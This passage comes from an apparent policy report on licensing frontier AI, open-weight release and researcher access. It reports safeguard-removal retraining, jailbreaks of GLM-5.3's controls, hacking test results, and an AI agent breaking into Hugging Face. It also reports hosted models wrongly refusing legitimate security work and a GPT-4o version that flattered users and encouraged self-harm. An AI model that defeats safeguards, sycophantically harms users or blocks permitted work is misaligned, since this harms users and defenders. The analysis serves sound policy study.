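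Size thresholds reduce the burden on small companies. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold would spare the small developer in the example the cost of an outside evaluator. But a fixed threshold can discourage growth. If a requirement that cost $20 million to meet began at $500 million in revenue, a company that grew from $495 million to $505 million would add $10 million in revenue and $20 million in costs. A size threshold can also exempt small developers that build dangerous models. A better rule would exempt companies whose models lack dangerous capabilities, and have the government pay for testing when a small company's model might have them.

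If a licensing law has no end date, its beneficiaries can keep it just by preventing Congress from acting. The airlines' protection lasted 40 years under such a law. If the law expires after five years, its beneficiaries have to persuade Congress to renew it. An expiry date is therefore useful when a license mostly keeps out competitors, but dangerous when the license works and the industry dislikes it, because lobbyists could end it just by delaying the vote. Congress could reduce that risk by letting only the approval requirement expire and keeping the duties to test models, report incidents and protect model weights.

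## Effects on open-weight release and independent research

Lower fees and size exemptions can make a license affordable for a small developer, but they don't help a developer that wants to publish its weights. Once other people have copies, the developer can't meet some of the usual license conditions, however much it spends.

### Conditions that end at the download

| License condition | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
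|---|---|---|
| Check who the users are | The host checks them when they sign up | Nobody has to sign up |
| Watch for misuse | The host sees every request | The developer sees nothing |
| Repair a weak safeguard | The host changes it for everyone at once | The developer publishes a new version, which users can ignore |
| Withdraw the model | The host switches it off | The developer can stop offering it, but existing copies still work |

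*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

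A regulator could therefore approve a model for hosting but refuse to let the developer publish its weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, reach a similar conclusion without proposing a license. They write for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. In their view, warning signs in pre-release tests should trigger action at lower capability levels for an open-weight model, because the developer loses most of its other protections on release.

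They also point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never take published weights back, which gives an unsure regulator a reason to delay a release. Each delay might seem minor to the regulator, but it would burden the people who wanted the weights.

### Who needs the weights

Some research is impossible without the weights. For example, researchers who study how a model represents a lie need to read and alter its internal numbers, but a hosted model usually returns only answers. Casper and colleagues note that outsiders could do safety research on a near-frontier model after the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1. Published weights also let a second laboratory repeat an experiment on the same model years later, when a host may have retired it.

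The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists privacy among the benefits of open-weight models, and Tse and colleagues mention benefits for speakers of less common languages, whom large developers may neglect. Anyone with enough hardware can keep using an open-weight model when a company or government switches off a hosted one, as happened to Anthropic's customers for 18 days in June.

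Open-weight models are often cheaper than closed ones, but not always. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives costs from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index at $0.68 per task, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. But Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 cost $0.84 per task, the same as the closed Grok 4.6, which scored one point higher.

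Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. They omit that the report limits this remark to models "not capable enough to be dangerous." A license for dangerous capabilities would concern more capable models.

### The evidence of added risk

The clearest harm from open-weight models so far involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

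The evidence on hacking changed quickly in 2026. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They gave it 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The network had no defenders, so a real one would probably have been harder to attack. K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of these tasks.

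GLM-5.3 appeared a few weeks later and was much stronger. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Claude Mythos Preview's 56. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

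Z.ai had seen the danger and held back the weights for about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted to test and strengthen its safety controls, and that vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. But Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later got past the controls in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. Stronger controls would have helped only against people who didn't know how to retrain the model.

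A dangerous capability shown in a test may not lead to harm. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's staff couldn't identify the model from the log of more than 17,000 events they recovered, and learned that it came from OpenAI only when OpenAI told them.

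The Chinese government may restrict some of these releases itself. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If officials counted publishing weights as an export, Chinese developers might need Beijing's permission to release models such as GLM-5.3. The draft was still open for comment that month.

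### Removing a capability before release

A ban on releasing a model's weights would be unnecessary if the developer could remove the dangerous capability before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability kept rising with further training. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the middle stage of training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

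It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of its choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

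Gain over K3 without the cuts: 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points

Gain over K3 with the cuts: 81.0 − 33.3 = 47.7 points

The released model kept 83% of the improvement. The cuts doubled its failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails on one flaw can try another.

One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking draws on general programming skill. A model that can trace why a large program crashes already has much of the skill needed to make it crash on purpose. Similarly, when Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to discover flaws, the model's score at exploiting them more than doubled, which the company hadn't intended.

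The timing of the cuts probably mattered too. The Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the cuts presumably did not remove whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original training.

Moonshot also set itself the modest goal of not releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7% on the same test. Publishing the model without the cuts would therefore have raised the best score among downloadable models by about five points, so the cuts made little difference to the capabilities available to attackers.

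Filtering works better when it starts at the beginning of training and covers a separate body of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on filtered data from the start. They did not regain the missing knowledge during as many as 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of text), which made them more than ten times as resistant to retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Casper and colleagues add that such filtering has greatly reduced what models know about biological threats. One filter took less than 1% of the computing used in training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But another team applied a filter to gpt-oss and found it ineffective, so results depend on how the filtering is done.

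Resistance to 300 million tokens sounds expensive to overcome, but the computing is cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with 7 billion parameters:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 1.3 × 10^19 operations

One H100 chip can do that in about nine hours, which costs less than $20 at the rental price assumed earlier. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to collect the right text. Somebody with a library of papers on dangerous viruses already has most of what they need, and could also just paste the relevant papers into a prompt.

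Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go further in *DETER*, training a model to get worse at predicting unwanted text while it learns everything else. In a test that treated medical knowledge as unwanted, a model with a billion parameters needed more than 20 times as much retraining to recover that knowledge as a model protected only by data filtering. That is a large gain, but frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times bigger, and virologists would not want a model that is weak in medicine.

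A regulator could use these methods as a middle option, letting a developer publish a filtered model but offer the full version only through a host, to licensed users. To check the filtering, testers would have to retrain the model as an attacker would and then measure what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers this necessary for judging the worst case. The developer would also need to know about the filtering requirement early, because adding it after the model is finished may mean training the model again from the start.

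The middle option looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because a developer can leave out most of virology and still have a good programming assistant. Casper and colleagues treat the separation of offensive from defensive hacking as an open question, and Moonshot's result suggests that separating the two will be difficult.

### When researchers need permission

If dangerous capabilities are available only through a host, researchers depend on that host for access, and its safeguards may block legitimate work. In July, Hugging Face staff wanted AI models to analyze an intruder's log, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploits. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosted models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's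 Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the education company Coursera, had similar trouble with a routine job. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng describes asking two hosted models to look for flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent that Ng's team had released. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks and then refused to continue. The software running Anthropic's Fable 5 tried to hand the job to a weaker model. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 completed the review. Ng campaigns for open models and chose an example that supports them, but the refusals had no obvious benefit.

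These cases show that safeguards block legitimate work, but not how often, because people whose requests go through don't write about it. To measure a refusal rate, a company could have security professionals label a random sample of blocked requests as legitimate or not, and publish the results by field.

A user license is meant to solve this problem, and it might have done so for Hugging Face, since the lowest tier of Anthropic's current program covers responding to an attack. But even a two-day review is long when an intruder is moving through a company's systems over a weekend, so a defender would have to apply before an attack. For the same reason, Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware.

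The second difficulty was that the log referred to stolen passwords and access keys. Hugging Face was glad that none of them left its systems. A host that retains data to catch misuse, as Anthropic does, would have kept a copy of the log for a while. University researchers face the same issue with patient records, or with an unpublished flaw they have promised a software company they will keep secret.

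Application forms often suit academics badly. A doctoral student who studies how models help with attacks may have no clients, security certificates or company, and individuals can't get access to the upper tiers. The student may also need the model to misbehave, because the thesis is about that behavior. A month's wait for approval is tolerable in a four-year project but could use up most of the time before a conference deadline. Dias and colleagues found that research on anthrax and Ebola produced fewer papers per dollar after the United States licensed pathogen research, and slow approvals could have a similar effect here.

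Independent security researchers face a further problem when hosts require proof of authorization. Many look for flaws in products that anyone can buy, then report what they find. Nobody has hired them to do this, so they have no contract to show.

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, sometimes under pseudonyms, and an identity check would exclude those who want to stay anonymous. A host could instead accept a public record of good work, but an attacker can build one. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. A reviewer relying on that record would have approved this person until 2024, when an engineer found a back door in Jia Tan's releases.

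Foreign scientists can be excluded for reasons unrelated to their work, such as the June order on Fable 5 or a company's distrust of their government. They can't fix such an application by sending better documents.

All these people can fall back on open-weight models. Hugging Face and Ng lost some time to the refusals but could still do the work. If a government licensed users strictly and also kept open-weight models with the same abilities off the market, a wrongful refusal would stop the work altogether. A government that licenses both developers and users therefore needs a much better appeals process than one that licenses only users.

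### Safe harbors and shared computers

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed a legal and a technical safe harbor for researchers who test AI models. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under the technical safe harbor, it would agree not to close their accounts for doing so. The technical safe harbor matters because testing a safeguard looks just like trying to defeat it, and researchers who lose their accounts halfway through a study may be unable to finish it.

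The Department of Justice already has a policy of this kind for ordinary hacking law. Since 2022 it has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing that aims to improve security and avoids harm. Companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw the policy.

A government user license would need a safe harbor for researchers written into the law, because using a dangerous capability without permission could be an offense. Any ban on removing an open-weight model's safeguards would also need an exception, because it would otherwise outlaw the retraining experiments that measure how well those safeguards hold.

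A safe harbor protects researchers from punishment but doesn't give them a model or the chips to run it. Running a very large model on two eight-chip servers around the clock for a year would cost about $280,000 at $2 per chip-hour, more than most university laboratories can spend on one project. In 2024, the National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource, which gives successful applicants computing time, data and models.

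A government could build on this by letting vetted researchers study dangerous models inside a secure facility. The US Census Bureau similarly lets approved researchers analyze confidential records in secure rooms or over a controlled connection, and staff review the results before releasing them. An AI research center could hold closed model weights that developers would never send to a university, and students could examine but not copy them. Developers would have to trust the center's security, since a single intruder could steal several companies' weights at once. Foreign researchers might also have trouble getting access.

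### Research exemptions and their abuse

A research exemption would let some people work without a license. American export rules have one for "fundamental research," so scientists don't need a license to share results they intend to publish. It would not have helped a foreign postdoc in June, because it covers the results of research but not controlled technology that someone hands over so the research can take place. An AI law that copied the wording could have the same gap.

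The main objection to research exemptions is that attackers and companies will claim them. An attacker could forge credentials, as Larry Wayne Harris did to get plague bacteria. More subtly, a company could claim the exemption for its ordinary development work, because nearly everything a frontier developer does before release is research in some sense. If the lawyers who read the European Union's research exemption broadly are right, the exemption removes oversight from testing, the stage at which the best-documented accident happened.

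The Justice Department's policy deals with false claims to be doing research by looking at conduct. For example, calling it research doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner. This works for prosecutors because they act after the event, but an official deciding whether to give someone a dangerous model has to judge before there is any conduct to look at.

Lawmakers could limit the damage by exempting researchers from waiting for approval while keeping other rules in place. A university laboratory could register its project and start work immediately, but it would have to keep the model on secured machines and accept inspections, much as the holder of a general license for nuclear materials must follow set conditions. The exemption could end as soon as anyone published the weights or sold access to them. It could also exclude the few capabilities that might cause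 mass deaths, such as detailed help with making a virus more dangerous. The case for checking each project first is much stronger for these capabilities, because even an honest researcher's carelessness could be disastrous.
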